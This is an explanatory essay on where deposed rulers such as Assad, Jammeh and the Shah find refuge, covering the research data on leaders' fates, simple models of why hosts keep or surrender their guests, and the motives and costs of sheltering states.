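# Sanctuary states and patrons that shelter deposed leaders

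## Where deposed rulers go

Early on 8 December 2024, as rebels entered Damascus, President Bashar al-Assad of Syria flew out in a plane with its transponder off. He landed at Hmeimim, the Russian airbase on the Syrian coast, and went on to Moscow, where his wife and children were already waiting. Russia had declined to send forces to save his government, but its foreign minister had worked through Turkey and Qatar, which had contacts among the rebels, to get him out alive. *Assad's final hours in Syria* (Nakhoul, Gebeily and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs the escape from interviews with 14 people, most of whom spoke anonymously.

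Many rulers before Assad avoided prison or death by moving to another country. A host, or sanctuary state, is the country where a deposed ruler lives under protection. A patron is a stronger state that supported the ruler in office and may protect the ruler afterwards. Russia has been both for Assad. Its intervention in 2015 helped turn the civil war in his favour, and the Kremlin spokesman said in TASS's *Decision to grant asylum to Assad, his family, was made by Putin* that Vladimir Putin himself decided to give him asylum. India had also backed Sheikh Hasina, the prime minister of Bangladesh, and took her in after a student-led uprising overthrew her in August 2024, according to SpaceWar's *Autocratic leaders who fled* (2024).

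A deposed ruler may find shelter in a different country from the one that helped him escape. Andry Rajoelina, the president of Madagascar, left the island in October 2025 aboard a French military aircraft, according to allAfrica's *A Year After Madagascar's Gen Z Protests and Rajoelina's Ouster* (2026). A year later he was living in the United Arab Emirates, according to allAfrica's *Un an après avoir fui le pays, que devient Andry Rajoelina?* (2026).

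A guarantor is an outside party that undertakes to see a promise of safety kept, and it may have no territory to offer. Yahya Jammeh of Gambia gave up power in January 2017, after losing an election and at first refusing to go, and moved to Equatorial Guinea, which became his host. The West African regional bloc ECOWAS, the African Union and the United Nations acted as guarantors. They jointly pledged to respect his security and rights, and promised that no country would suffer for taking him in, as the political scientists Daniel Krcmaric and Abel Escribà-Folch recount in Good Authority's *Where do ousted dictators go?* (2017). A host controls the border and the police, and so decides who can reach the ruler, whereas a guarantor elsewhere can only put pressure on those who might harm him. In Assad's case, Turkey and Qatar helped with the passage out, and nothing in the reporting suggests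 that they undertook anything more.

Jammeh's departure was also an exit deal, in which a ruler gives up power in return for safety, and often money or status. Assad had almost no power left to trade by the time he left, so his departure hardly counts as one. The successor is the government or armed group that takes over in either case.

### What happens to rulers who lose office

Most rulers who lose office go home unpunished. The best-known evidence comes from Archigos, a dataset of political leaders in 188 countries from 1875 to 2004. In *Introducing Archigos*, Goemans, Gleditsch and Chiozza identified who held power in each country, whatever their formal title, and recorded each leader's fate within a year of leaving office as no punishment, exile, imprisonment or death.

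| How the ruler lost office | Rulers | Undisturbed | Exile | Prison | Death |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the rules (election, term limit, retirement) | 1,893 | 93% | 5% | 2% | 0.2% |
| Against the rules, at the hands of domestic opponents | 567 | 19% | 43% | 18% | 20% |
| Removed by another state | 72 | 22% | 54% | 22% | 1% |
| All, including 41 in the category for illness and natural death | 2,573 | 75% | 15% | 6% | 5% |

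The danger rulers faced after losing power depended almost entirely on how they left office. Only about one in five of those removed by a coup, a revolt or a rebel victory were left undisturbed. Exile was the most common result, with 241 cases, slightly more than prison and death combined (216). But of all 376 exiled rulers, 93 had left office under their country's ordinary rules.

Some of the coding choices matter for judging how safe exile is. Goemans and colleagues counted refuge in a foreign embassy as exile, because they treated embassies as foreign territory, and they counted house arrest as prison. They did not systematically follow anyone past the first year. A president who fled prosecutors eighteen months after leaving office would appear as undisturbed, while one who fled at once but returned after a few weeks would appear as an exile. Refuge in a diplomatic mission also does not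 always protect a leader. In Haiti, where 64 percent of former leaders met one of the three bad fates, a mob dragged a fallen president out of the French legation in 1915 and killed him.

Leaders' fates also vary by type of dictatorship. In *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions*, Geddes, Wright and Frantz combined the Archigos data on leaders' fates with their own data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. In personalist dictatorships, where one individual and a narrow circle control policy, appointments and the security forces, 69 percent of leaders faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37 percent in dictatorships dominated by a ruling party. Part of the reason is that a party often outlives its leader, so his old allies decide what happens to him, rather than the enemies who would decide if the whole regime fell.

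A deposed leader's fate also depends on the regime that follows. Only 16 percent of personalist leaders escaped all three fates when another autocracy took over, compared with 36 percent when a democracy did. For leaders of party regimes, the figures were 36 and 80 percent. Personalist leaders therefore have the greatest need for refuge, and they need it even when democrats are about to take power.

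Fallen rulers usually choose exile to avoid something worse, so there is reason to doubt that it belongs with prison and execution as a punishment, which is how these studies class it. In *Is exile a dead end* (Good Authority, 2026), the political scientists Isabelle DeSisto and Elizabeth Nugent define exile as forced emigration that a regime uses to punish people for their politics. That definition fits a dissident whom the police put on a plane, but it fits Assad badly, because the rebels did not banish him and would presumably have preferred to catch him.

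Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, tested the punishment label by following exiles for much longer than a year. They traced 91 leaders who went abroad after political upheavals between 1970 and 2014 and found that 53 (58 percent) eventually went home. Excluding those still abroad, about two thirds had returned and one third had died in exile. Assassins killed only two of the 91.

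Leaders who returned did so after an average of 2,416 days, or more than six and a half years, but the time varied widely. Alfredo Ovando Candia of Bolivia spent one day in the Argentine embassy, while Goukouni Oueddei of Chad was away for 27 years. The home government permitted over 70 percent of the returns. The same researchers, Hidaka, Kubota and Yukawa, later reported in *Life after exile* (2025) that most exiled leaders eventually return and resume power.

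That is good evidence against treating exile as a milder kind of prison sentence, but weaker evidence about what a dictator responsible for killings should expect. The 91 include elected leaders whom soldiers had driven out, such as Chatichai Choonhavan of Thailand, who was home within five months, and Archbishop Makarios of Cyprus, who returned as president after about five months. An average over such different people is a poor guide to any one of them. Roughly a third of the 91 changed host at some point.

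### The hosts since 1946

Unlike the Archigos team, Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric looked only at dictators. They collected the destinations of all those who went into exile from 1946 onwards, nearly 100 cases according to An-Najah National University's *How international justice makes it harder dictators step down* (2017). They report in Good Authority that 52 countries had taken in at least one. The leading hosts were the United States, the United Kingdom, Russia, Argentina and France, which each took in five or more.

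Deposed rulers are spread thinly across many host countries. The five leading hosts account for at least 25 of the exiles, which leaves about 70 for the other 47 countries, or about one and a half each, so most hosts have taken in only one or two. There is no settled group of sanctuary states open to any falling dictator, and hosts include democracies and dictatorships, great powers and small neighbours. Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines went to Hawaii and Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti to the French Riviera, both in 1986. Idi Amin of Uganda lived in Saudi Arabia, and Mobutu Sese Seko of Zaire went to Morocco. Ties between the two countries, distance and the host's form of government all help to predict where a ruler goes.

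Exile also became rarer. By 2012, fewer than 10 percent of ousted dictators were going abroad. Krcmaric (2018), in *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, links this decline to the fear of prosecution among leaders who presided over atrocities. Only a few dictators fall in any given year, so the downward trend is more reliable than the exact figure for 2012.

This figure is also not directly comparable to the 43 percent in Archigos, which covers rulers of every kind, including elected ones, whom domestic opponents removed against the rules over some 130 years. The 2012 figure covers only dictators and follows a long decline. Many dictators also lose power to members of their own regime rather than to enemies, and a ruler retired by his own party has less reason to flee. Geddes and colleagues find that the dictatorship survives the dictator's departure about half the time.

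All these series end well before the present. The regime data of Geddes and colleagues end in 2010, the graph by Escribà-Folch and Krcmaric in 2012, and the sample of Kubota and colleagues in 2014. One of the last exiles in that sample is Viktor Yanukovych, the Ukrainian president who fled Kyiv in February 2014 and reappeared in Russia (Africanews, *Madagascar's president joins growing list of ousted leaders*, 2025).

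More rulers have left their countries since then. Jammeh went to Equatorial Guinea in 2017. Ashraf Ghani of Afghanistan fled to the United Arab Emirates when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021, as the political scientist Ali Riaz notes in a newspaper column. Gotabaya Rajapaksa of Sri Lanka left for the Maldives in July 2022 and returned home about two months later, according to a list in Newsday. Hasina and Assad fled in 2024, and Rajoelina in 2025.

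These names do not show that exile is reviving, because journalists compile such lists from leaders who fled, and calculating a rate also requires the number who fell and stayed. The recent cases do show that a host's willingness depends on who is asking. The Emirates accepted Ghani and Rajoelina. Assad had also hoped to go there before he settled for Moscow, but members of his circle told Nakhoul and colleagues that the Emiratis turned him down because they feared an international backlash.

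### Why a ruler needs an outsider's promise

Rulers go abroad because they cannot rely on a successor's promise to leave them alone at home. Suppose a ruler still commands the army, and the opposition offers him a quiet retirement in his own country if he resigns. Both sides might prefer that to a war. But once he resigns, he can no longer punish a broken promise. His successor would still have reasons to break it, since a trial would please the public and a former ruler with followers in the army remains a threat. The ruler can foresee this, so he refuses the offer and fights on.

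Economists and political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side will later be able to gain by breaking its promise. This can happen even if the opposition leaders are sincere, because they may later lose an election to people who never promised anything. The ruler wants a credible promise, one that its maker will still have reason to keep when the time comes.

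A professional army or a strong party that survives the change of government may be able to hold the successor to a grant of immunity. Geddes and colleagues suggest that personalist dictators fare so badly because they leave no such institution behind, and that an outsider who wants one to step down would probably also have to offer safe exile. In exile, the ruler depends on the host's promise of safety instead of the successor's. That helps only as long as the host has its own reasons to keep the ruler safe.

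Others can use the law to test the host's promise, most directly through extradition, in which one state formally hands a person over to another for trial or punishment. The successor government requests extradition, and the host can decide on legal grounds, political grounds or both. After a Syrian court sentenced Assad to death in his absence, Singh (2026), in *Where is Bashar al-Assad?*, identified the death penalty and the trial in absentia as legal obstacles to his return. Moscow simply called its grant of asylum final, according to Observador's *Rússia reitera recusa em entregar à Síria presidente deposto Bashar al-Assad* (2026).

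Under universal jurisdiction, a state's courts claim the power to try certain grave crimes, such as torture or genocide, wherever they happened and whoever committed them. A deposed ruler who is safe in the host state may therefore risk prosecution in a country that had no part in the conflict, for example while traveling there to see a doctor.

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague is the permanent court for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. It can issue a warrant for a former head of state, but it has no police force and depends on states to make arrests. An amnesty from a deposed leader's successor binds neither the court nor foreign judges who claim universal jurisdiction. Kim (2024), who studies the exile of rebel leaders, argues that the court and universal jurisdiction have together made it increasingly difficult to settle conflicts through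 amnesty. States that join the court must cooperate with it, which makes them unreliable places to hide. Equatorial Guinea, where Jammeh settled, had not joined.

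## How an outside party makes a promise of safety believable

A ruler who negotiates his own departure has to give up the army before he receives the safety he was promised, so he may stay and fight even when everyone would be better off if he retired quietly. Sutter (1995), in *Settling Old Scores*, called this the punishment dilemma: the pact is worthless to the ruler because his successor can still punish him after the handover.

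An outside party can take the ruler in, so that the ruler's safety no longer depends on the successor's promise. For decades, exile protected even rulers as brutal as Idi Amin, according to Krcmaric (2018) in *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*. Alternatively, the outside party can leave the ruler at home and stand ready to punish the successor for breaking the promise. Suppose a trial would be worth 20 to the successor, in votes and peace of mind, and the guarantor threatens to impose a loss of 50 in response. The promise then holds as long as the successor believes the guarantor is more than 40% likely to act, since 0.4 × 50 = 20.

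### The ruler's choice

An example with invented numbers shows how much the ruler must trust a host before he agrees to leave. Let power be worth 100 to him, a safe retirement 60 (at home or abroad) and punishment 0. If he fights, he stays in office with probability 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.3 × 100 = 30. If he resigns and stays in the country, his opponents keep their promise of safety with probability 0.2, so resigning is worth 0.2 × 60 = 12, and he prefers to fight. Exile is worth 60 times the probability that the host protects him, so he prefers it to fighting only if he thinks that probability is above 0.5.

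A ruler will therefore accept an uncertain promise from a host if his alternatives are worse, and that depends on the war. If his chance of surviving a fight drops to 0.1, fighting is worth 10. He would then go to a host he thought had only a 0.17 chance of keeping its promise, and would even take the 12 on offer at home. If his chance rises to 0.6, fighting is worth 60 and no host can offer him anything better. This is one reason rulers leave so late. By the time they are willing to go, their enemies may be close enough to victory to see no point in letting them leave.

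The 0.2 is pessimistic but not unreasonable. In the Archigos data, only 19 percent of the rulers whom domestic opponents removed against the rules were left undisturbed, though many of the others had fled before anyone could test a promise.

A good offer of exile can also lead the successor to harm the deposed leader. Escribà-Folch (2008), in *El destino de los dictadores tras el poder*, modelled the moment just after a dictator's fall. The opposition chooses whether to pardon him, punish him formally or kill him. If it tries to punish him, he can submit, fight back or flee, and a foreign state either receives him or sends him back. The opposition most wants to put him on trial, but it would rather pardon him for now and hope to prosecute later than see him settle abroad, beyond the reach of its courts and perhaps planning a return. Killing him becomes more attractive when he is very likely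 to find refuge, because the opposition expects him to escape otherwise. A believable offer of asylum is therefore of limited use unless somebody also secures his journey, as Russia did for Assad through its contacts with Turkey and Qatar.

### The host's choice

Once the ruler has arrived, his safety depends on a calculation by the host. Each year the guest brings the host some benefit, b, such as influence over his followers or the gratitude of allies, and some cost, c, such as strained relations with the successor. The host gives next year a weight d compared with this year. If nothing changes, keeping him is worth (b − c) + d(b − c) + d²(b − c) and so on, which adds up to (b − c)/(1 − d). Betrayal would also cost the host a reputation worth R. Against all this stands P, the price that somebody offers for him. The host keeps its guest while

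(b − c)/(1 − d) + R ≥ P.

With b = 3, c = 1, d = 0.9, R = 10 and P = 25, keeping him is worth 20 + 10 = 30, which is more than P, so he stays. Small changes in these values can reverse this result.

| Change from the starting values | Worth of keeping him | Price offered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 25 | The host keeps him |
| Yearly cost rises from 1 to 2.5 | 15 | 25 | The host gives him up |
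| Weight on next year falls from 0.9 to 0.8 | 20 | 25 | The host gives him up |
| No reputation at stake | 20 | 25 | The host gives him up |

Any burden above 1.5 is enough, so it does not have to reach 2.5. A small yearly annoyance matters this much because the host expects to bear it for many years. A government that expects to lose office soon gives less weight to the future, so it may sell a guest whom a secure government would keep on the same terms. The effect of reputation is harder to judge. Most hosts since 1946 have taken in only one or two dictators, and a state that never expects another such guest loses little by getting a reputation for betraying them. A patron with living allies has more to lose, because those allies can see how it treats a deposed friend.

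Exile therefore moves the commitment problem to another country without solving it. Sutter noted that asylum can ease the punishment dilemma but that the host may also have an incentive to renege. The ruler has to guess what b, c and P will be long after he can no longer influence them, and the host can't bind itself to refuse future offers.

A long retirement makes this worse. A host that is 95 percent reliable in any one year gives the ruler about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of twenty safe years, which is below the 50 percent he needed. To reach 50 percent over twenty years, the host would have to be about 96.6 percent reliable each year, and to reach 90 percent, about 99.5 percent reliable. Twenty years is a little long for a typical case. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) found that dictators who left office before a transition to democracy and had since died lived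 16.2 years on average after stepping down. Over that span, a host that is 95 percent reliable each year gives the ruler about a 44 percent chance, still below 50 percent.

These figures treat a betrayal in the nineteenth year as just as bad as one in the first, but a ruler may not. At 95 percent a year, he can expect about 12 safe years out of 20. If he values each safe year equally, the worth of exile to him rises from about 21.5 on the all-or-nothing view to roughly 37, and exile becomes a better choice than fighting. The danger is also likely to be concentrated around coups, elections and changes of alliance in the host country. A ruler who sees one coming can sometimes move on, as about a third of the exiles traced by Kubota and colleagues did.

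### Guarantors who protect people at home

The best evidence on outsiders who stand ready to punish comes from civil wars, in which whole armies face the ruler's problem. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, notes that 55 percent of wars between states from 1940 to 1990 ended through negotiation, but only 20 percent of civil wars did. States keep their armies when they make peace, while the parties to a civil war have to merge theirs into a single national force, and before that force exists each goes through a period in which it could not survive an attack.

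Walter examined 41 civil wars, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths a year. She counted a war as settled only if both sides had drafted the terms, the opposition survived as a bargaining party and the peace lasted at least five years. She defined a guarantee as any promise by an outside power to protect the parties while they carried out the treaty. She graded guarantees as weak (a public promise without troops), moderate (at least 500 soldiers deployed beforehand) or strong (at least 10,000).

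All six wars with an outside guarantee ended in a settlement, compared with two of the 35 without one. Those two, Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, fit the theory fairly well. Neither side in either war had organised forces of its own that could launch a surprise attack, so there was no dangerous interval.

To test whether outsiders simply back deals that would have worked anyway, Walter looked only at the 17 wars in which the parties negotiated seriously. All six with an outside guarantee ended in settlement, compared with two of the eleven without one. Across all 41 wars, long and bloody ones were more likely to end in settlement, but neither length nor bloodshed made a difference among these 17. A military stalemate still made settlement more likely, but mediation did not, and half of the successful treaties had no mediator.

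She also found in the record of the talks that negotiators cared about guarantees, often more than about land or elections. In Uganda in December 1985, the two sides had agreed to share power and form a joint army, but Britain and Canada declined to join the planned peacekeeping force, and nobody carried out the accord. Robert Mugabe, who led one of the guerrilla movements fighting white rule in Rhodesia, said in 1977 that he would rather control the army and let his opponents hold every seat in parliament than the reverse.

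The 1979 agreement that turned Rhodesia into Zimbabwe used both of an outsider's methods, protection by foreign troops and the right to move abroad. The guerrillas signed only after Britain agreed to send 1,200 Commonwealth soldiers who would stay until a new government was in place. The soldiers were stationed in the camps where the guerrillas assembled, so an attack on a camp would also have been an attack on them. The white settlers kept a fifth of the seats in the lower house, control of the air force and, most importantly in Walter's view, dual citizenship with Britain, which allowed them to leave if the promises at home failed.

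Six cases is a small sample, however. A guarantee that worked only 60 percent of the time would still succeed six times in a row about once in twenty tries. Some of the coding also favors the theory. Walter counts the 1976 agreement in Lebanon, which Syrian troops enforced, as a success, although most histories date the Lebanese civil war from 1975 to 1990.

Chad is a more troubling case. Under an accord of August 1979, Guinea, Benin and Congo were to supply a neutral force, but it did not arrive on schedule, and by March 1980 the new unity government had collapsed. Walter's results contain no failed settlement with a guarantee, so she must have counted Chad as a war without one. That is reasonable in a study of guarantees that outsiders delivered. But a ruler deciding whether to sign can judge only the promise, and promised guarantees have a worse record than the six successes out of six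 in Walter's results.

Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace* (2002), covers wars that began between 1940 and 1992. It reports that negotiations with a guarantor "almost always" succeed, a slightly more cautious claim than the article's finding that they always did. About 62 percent of negotiations produced a signed bargain, but the parties never carried out almost half of those bargains, which supports the idea that enforcement is a bigger obstacle than agreement. The book also gives more weight to the treaty's terms. Parties needed guaranteed shares of political, military or territorial power as well as an outside protector.

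*Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* challenges Walter's claim that peace requires forceful guarantees from outsiders. Her own account of Nicaragua in 1989 gives that challenge some support. The outside force there consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could hardly have defeated either army. The treaty promised the Contra rebels 23 self-governing zones covering a fifth of the country, and the Sandinistas kept command of the army after they lost the election. Each side may have relied mainly on its own territory or troops for protection.

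The doubt about selection is also hard to settle. Twenty years after Walter's article, Dwyer (2017) observed in *Window for Peace* that no one had systematically studied how guarantees come about. If outsiders mostly back settlements they expect to succeed, part of the gap Walter found between guaranteed and unguaranteed wars reflects the guarantors' good judgement. Probably not all of it does, because the strongest guarantees in her data went to treaties with the vaguest political terms, such as the two Lebanese agreements, which a guarantor looking for easy successes would not pick.

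A deposed ruler needs protection for the rest of his life, whereas Walter's guarantors had to stay only until a new government and a new national army existed, which might take a year or two. Walter also observes that a disarmament plan 95 percent free of risk may look acceptable on paper and still fail to persuade the people who have to disarm. A ruler with an equally reliable host faces that risk every year, not just once as they did.

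### Constitutions written by the outgoing regime

Some rulers find a guarantee of safety without foreign help. Albertus and Menaldo studied what happened to the last dictator within a year of 113 transitions to democracy between 1875 and 2004. In 54 cases, the new democracy began under a constitution inherited from the dictatorship, and five of those dictators (9 percent) suffered exile, prison or death. In the other 59 cases, 14 dictators did (24 percent).

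When General Augusto Pinochet gave up Chile's presidency in 1990, the constitution written under his rule stayed in force. It made members of the old elite senators for life, tilted the electoral system in their favour and let the military choose its own commander. South Africa's 1993 constitution gave the outgoing National Party a place in government until 1999 and protected soldiers, police and civil servants from replacement.

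A new democracy may tolerate constitutional protections for the old regime because repealing a constitution takes a broad coalition, which is hard to assemble. The text also gives the army and the old elite clear terms to defend together, so they can easily spot and resist a breach. A government that ignores one constitutional protection also makes every other law look less secure, including those its own supporters depend on. The threat of force may help protect the constitution too. An army that has handed over power can take it back, and Sutter saw that possibility as a way for military rulers to make civilians keep their promises.

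Strong dictators may be able both to impose constitutions and to escape punishment, without the constitution itself protecting them. Albertus and Menaldo tried to separate the effect of the constitution from that of the dictator's strength by using the age of the state and the effectiveness of its legislature under the dictatorship to predict which democracies would inherit a constitution. Among dictators in office during the last year before democracy, those who left an inherited constitution still fared better. They also point to weak leaders who escaped punishment under one, such as B. J. Habibie of Indonesia, and to powerful ones who left none and suffered for it, such as Ferdinand Marcos. The method assumes that an old state with a working legislature protects former rulers only through the constitution, which is open to doubt because such a state might also have steadier courts and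 less desire for revenge.

These rates are much more favourable to the ruler than the 0.2 in the worked example. Across both groups, 94 of the 113 dictators went unpunished. If a ruler expected the average treatment, resigning would be worth about 50 to him and he would not need a host. On the same scale, an inherited constitution raises the value of resigning from about 46 to 54, which would be enough to change the decision of a ruler with an even chance of winning a fight. But the rulers who allowed a transition were probably those who already had reason to feel safe, and those who expected to be executed would have stayed in power or fled earlier. Counting exile as a punishment also understates how well some of the dictators did.

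A constitution binds only people inside the country. The study also follows leaders for only a year after they leave office, so it counts Pinochet as unpunished even though British police arrested him in London in 1998.

### What a guarantor needs

According to Walter, a guarantor must have its own interest in keeping the promise, be able and willing to punish a violation by force, and send a costly signal of resolve, such as posting troops where an attack would hit them. A ruler planning for the rest of his life needs a guarantor that is also beyond his successor's reach, likely to last, and accessible to the people it protects, and whose interest in keeping the promise will continue.

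A deposed leader on foreign ground can still be within the successor's reach, as the mob in Haiti's French legation showed. Even a host hundreds of miles away can depend on the successor for trade, fuel or security, which gives the successor influence over c and P.

A guarantor's strength matters relative to that of whoever might pursue the ruler. The successful guarantors Walter studied could generally overpower the parties they were watching, as Syria could in Lebanon and Britain could in Zimbabwe. If the ruler has many enemies abroad, the comparison has to include the successor's allies as well.

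The guarantor's interest has to last after the agreement is signed. Old colonial ties, investments and alliances all helped in Walter's cases, and the guarantor did not need to be neutral. White Rhodesians seem to have trusted Britain more because they thought it was on their side. Walter is more doubtful about guarantees from international organisations, since any hesitation among the members weakens the threat to enforce the deal. Three such organisations pledged to ensure Yahya Jammeh's security, but his protection depends on Equatorial Guinea, which has its own reasons for sheltering him.

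A guarantor may also lose power, which ends any promise that rested on him personally. Emperor Haile Selassie of Ethiopia personally vouched for the safety of southern Sudanese rebels under the 1972 peace agreement. Ethiopian soldiers overthrew him two years later, and whatever protection the rebels had after that came from the agreement itself and from the southern soldiers it had placed in Sudan's national army.

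Finally, people in danger must be able to reach their protector, or the protector must be able to reach them. In Zimbabwe, the planners put many of the guerrillas' camps near the borders with Mozambique and Zambia, which gave the men a way out if the Rhodesian army attacked. Assad had a Russian airbase on Syria's coast. This need conflicts with the need for distance, because when a ruler can reach a neighbouring country in an hour, his successor can often reach it too.

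## Why states take in fallen rulers

A state shelters a deposed ruler only while it gains more than it loses by doing so, so a ruler seeking safety has to guess what a particular government would gain from taking him in. Governments seldom say this openly. They usually cite compassion or a wish for peace in his country, or give no explanation, so researchers have mostly had to infer the reasons from where rulers went.

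### Where dictators go

*Dictators in exile* (Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, 2016) is the most systematic attempt to explain where exiled dictators go. It paired the country each dictator left with the countries that might have taken him in, then compared the pairs in which he arrived with the rest. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch report in a summary for Good Authority that dictators tended to go to the former colonial power or a nearby country. They avoided democracies, unless the democracy was a major power allied with their country. That exception helps explain why the United States, the United Kingdom and France are among the five leading hosts.

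Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch also write that an "overwhelming number" of dictators from the developing world sought exile in the former colonial power. That can't mean nearly all of them, because at least 40 or so of the 52 host countries never ruled colonies, and those countries took in at least about two fifths of the nearly 100 exiles. Idi Amin, Mobutu and Jammeh all went somewhere other than the former colonial power. But a dictator might have gone to any of perhaps 150 countries, so even if only one exile in five had gone to the former colonial power, that would be 30 times the rate expected by chance.

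The effect of membership of the International Criminal Court is harder to assess because the court opened in 2002 and the data on dictators run to about 2012, a decade in which few dictators went abroad. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch argue that members rarely appeal to a fallen dictator. Kim (2024), in *The Narrowing Path*, tested a similar idea on 434 rebel leaders, 93 of whom went into exile after their wars began. Kim used membership of the court as one sign that a country might hand people over, partly because no database of extradition treaties covers most of the world. Kim found that rebel leaders implicated in serious abuses now choose destinations where prosecution is less likely. This supports the argument about dictators, though rebels often have a sponsor across the border and may have different destinations open to them.

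These patterns reveal little about motives, because the data include only cases in which a ruler asked for refuge and the host accepted. They don't distinguish a country that turned a dictator away from one he never approached. Few dictators go to democracies, perhaps because they distrust independent courts or because democratic governments refuse them. A colonial tie could matter because the former colonial power's government feels an obligation to the ruler, because its spies want to talk to him, or because he speaks the language and owns a flat in the capital. Kim points out that distance, language and colonial history also affect where ordinary refugees go, so part of the pattern may have nothing to do with the host's politics.

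### What a host may gain

A patron that looks after its fallen clients gives the clients still in office a reason to stay loyal. Stratfor's *The Bigger Picture Political Exile Reveals* (2016) suggests that a safe retirement can be part of the original bargain between patron and client, alongside protection in office. During the Cold War, France negotiated dozens of secret defence agreements with its former colonies, guaranteeing their security in return for economic and political concessions. In 1979 Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, appealed to loyalty when he complained publicly that Washington was leaving the deposed Shah of Iran without a refuge after 37 years of friendship.

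There is little proof that sheltering a fallen ally keeps other allies loyal, because nobody can observe one leader staying loyal because another was given refuge. Some cases that look like rewards for loyalty also began as less generous arrangements. France admitted Jean-Claude Duvalier of Haiti in 1986 for what it said would be about a week, while diplomats looked for another country to take him. No other country would, and he stayed for 25 years, so he appears in a table of exile destinations as a dictator sheltered by the former colonial power.

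Neighbours often have the more urgent aim of stopping a war or an uprising before it spreads. Nigeria took in Charles Taylor of Liberia in 2003 while rebels were besieging his capital. Saudi Arabia, which shares a long border with Yemen, treated President Ali Abdullah Saleh for bomb injuries in 2011 and hosted the signing of the agreement under which he gave up power. This motive is strong while the ruler is deciding whether to leave but fades within a year, because by then the host has what it wanted. A government that wants a quiet border might also do better to help him settle on another continent. In a study of revolutions from 1900 to 2014, DeSisto and Nugent report in Good Authority that exiled challengers who stayed in the region were more likely to make the fighting worse than those who settled far away.

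Sheltering a ruler can also be a favour to a great power. History News Network's *Sending Dictators to a Luxury Retirement?* recounts that the Shah and Raoul Cédras, Haiti's military dictator, both lived on Contadora, a small Panamanian island. Panama had no obvious quarrel or friendship with either man, but it received the Shah in December 1979, when Washington badly wanted him out of the United States. The treaties that would give Panama control of its canal had come into force weeks earlier. Panama received Cédras in 1994, just after American troops landed in Haiti to restore the elected president. The refuge of such a guest depends on a third government's gratitude, which may run out. The Shah left Panama after about three months, as Iran was preparing a request for his extradition.

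A fallen ruler can be useful to his host. He knows how his country's ministries make decisions and which of its generals take bribes, and Stratfor notes that hosts have found such intelligence tempting and sometimes rewarding. He may also have followers at home. *I’ll Be Back?* presents evidence that exiled rulers destabilise the countries they left, based on comparisons of civil conflict, coups and protests across countries and on comparisons of individual leaders. That instability may appeal to a host that dislikes the ruler's successor, and the host can use even an inactive exile as leverage. But an exiled ruler becomes less useful as his followers find other leaders and his information goes out of date. Rebel leaders seem to stay useful for longer. Kim mentions Gulbuddin Hekmatyar of Afghanistan, who directed his organisation from exile for 22 years.

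Personal debts have mattered in several cases. King Hassan II of Morocco sent troops to help Mobutu put down an invasion of Zaire in 1977 and gave him a home twenty years later. President Anwar Sadat of Egypt took the dying Shah back in 1980, when hardly anyone else would, and spoke of Iran's help to Egypt during the 1973 war. Zimbabwe's government said that Mengistu Haile Mariam of Ethiopia had helped its guerrillas before independence. Gratitude is a convenient explanation for hosts because it sounds better than calculation, but it is hard to see what Sadat stood to gain. Protection based on a personal tie may end when the host dies. After Hassan's death in 1999, a guest who had relied on his friendship would have had to build a new relationship with his son.

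Religion is usually mixed with other motives. Saudi Arabia, whose king is the custodian of Islam's two holiest sites, has sheltered Muslim rulers from Uganda, Pakistan and Tunisia, and its foreign minister described protecting people who seek refuge as an Arab custom. Even if the custom is sincere, it may not explain much, because it would apply equally to fallen rulers whom the kingdom did not take in.

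Fallen dictators tend to avoid democracies. Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch argue that this is because a dictatorship outside the reach of international courts can offer more credible protection. Their explanation is simpler than the idea that autocrats shelter one another out of fellow feeling, or at least because they dislike seeing an autocrat on trial. Solidarity also did not help Assad when he hoped to settle in the Emirates. If it matters, it probably makes states readier to accept a fallen ruler.

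Money is the motive with the weakest evidence, since neither side has a reason to publish the accounts. Fulgencio Batista of Cuba reportedly had to pay the Dominican dictator Rafael Trujillo large sums after fleeing to his country in 1959, and he left for Portugal within months. A small or poor state might shelter a rich exile for the money, but whatever a ruler could carry out of the country would be trivial to Saudi Arabia or Russia. Any host can also collect most of the money early, and after that the ruler only adds to its expenses.

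### What the guest costs

The most obvious risk of sheltering a deposed ruler is angering the government that replaced him. President Jimmy Carter resisted admitting the Shah for most of 1979, partly because he feared for the American embassy in Tehran. He gave way in October so that the Shah could have cancer treatment in New York. Within two weeks, Iranian students had seized the embassy, and they and the new government held 52 Americans for 444 days. The Shah was not the only reason for the seizure, but the hostage-takers demanded his return, and the episode probably made other governments warier of taking in deposed rulers.

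Exiles can also bring conflict to the country that shelters them. Foday Sankoh, who led a rebel movement in Sierra Leone, spent part of the 1990s in Liberia. Kim reports that his stay badly strained relations between the two countries and contributed to the conditions for Liberia's second civil war. The danger is smaller with former presidents, who usually arrive with a few relatives and bodyguards.

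Outright sanctions on a country merely for sheltering a former ruler seem to be rare. But Jammeh's guarantors needed to promise in 2017 that his host would not be punished, which shows that governments still worry about sanctions. The promise required almost nothing of the guarantors and gave a willing government one less reason to refuse.

How much protest a government faces at home for sheltering a fallen ruler depends on who lives in the country and whether they vote. When the Tunisian president Zine El Abidine Ben Ali landed in Jeddah in January 2011, some Saudis objected online, and Global Voices' *Saudi Arabia Fleeing Tunisian Ex President Ben Ali Lands in KSA* (2011) collected their messages. One user told Tunisians that the decision did not represent the Saudi people, and another asked them not to blame Saudis for the royal family's choice. The objectors could not complain to a parliament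 or vote the government out. France, which has a parliament, elections and several hundred thousand residents of Tunisian origin, did not let him in.

### Ben Ali in Saudi Arabia

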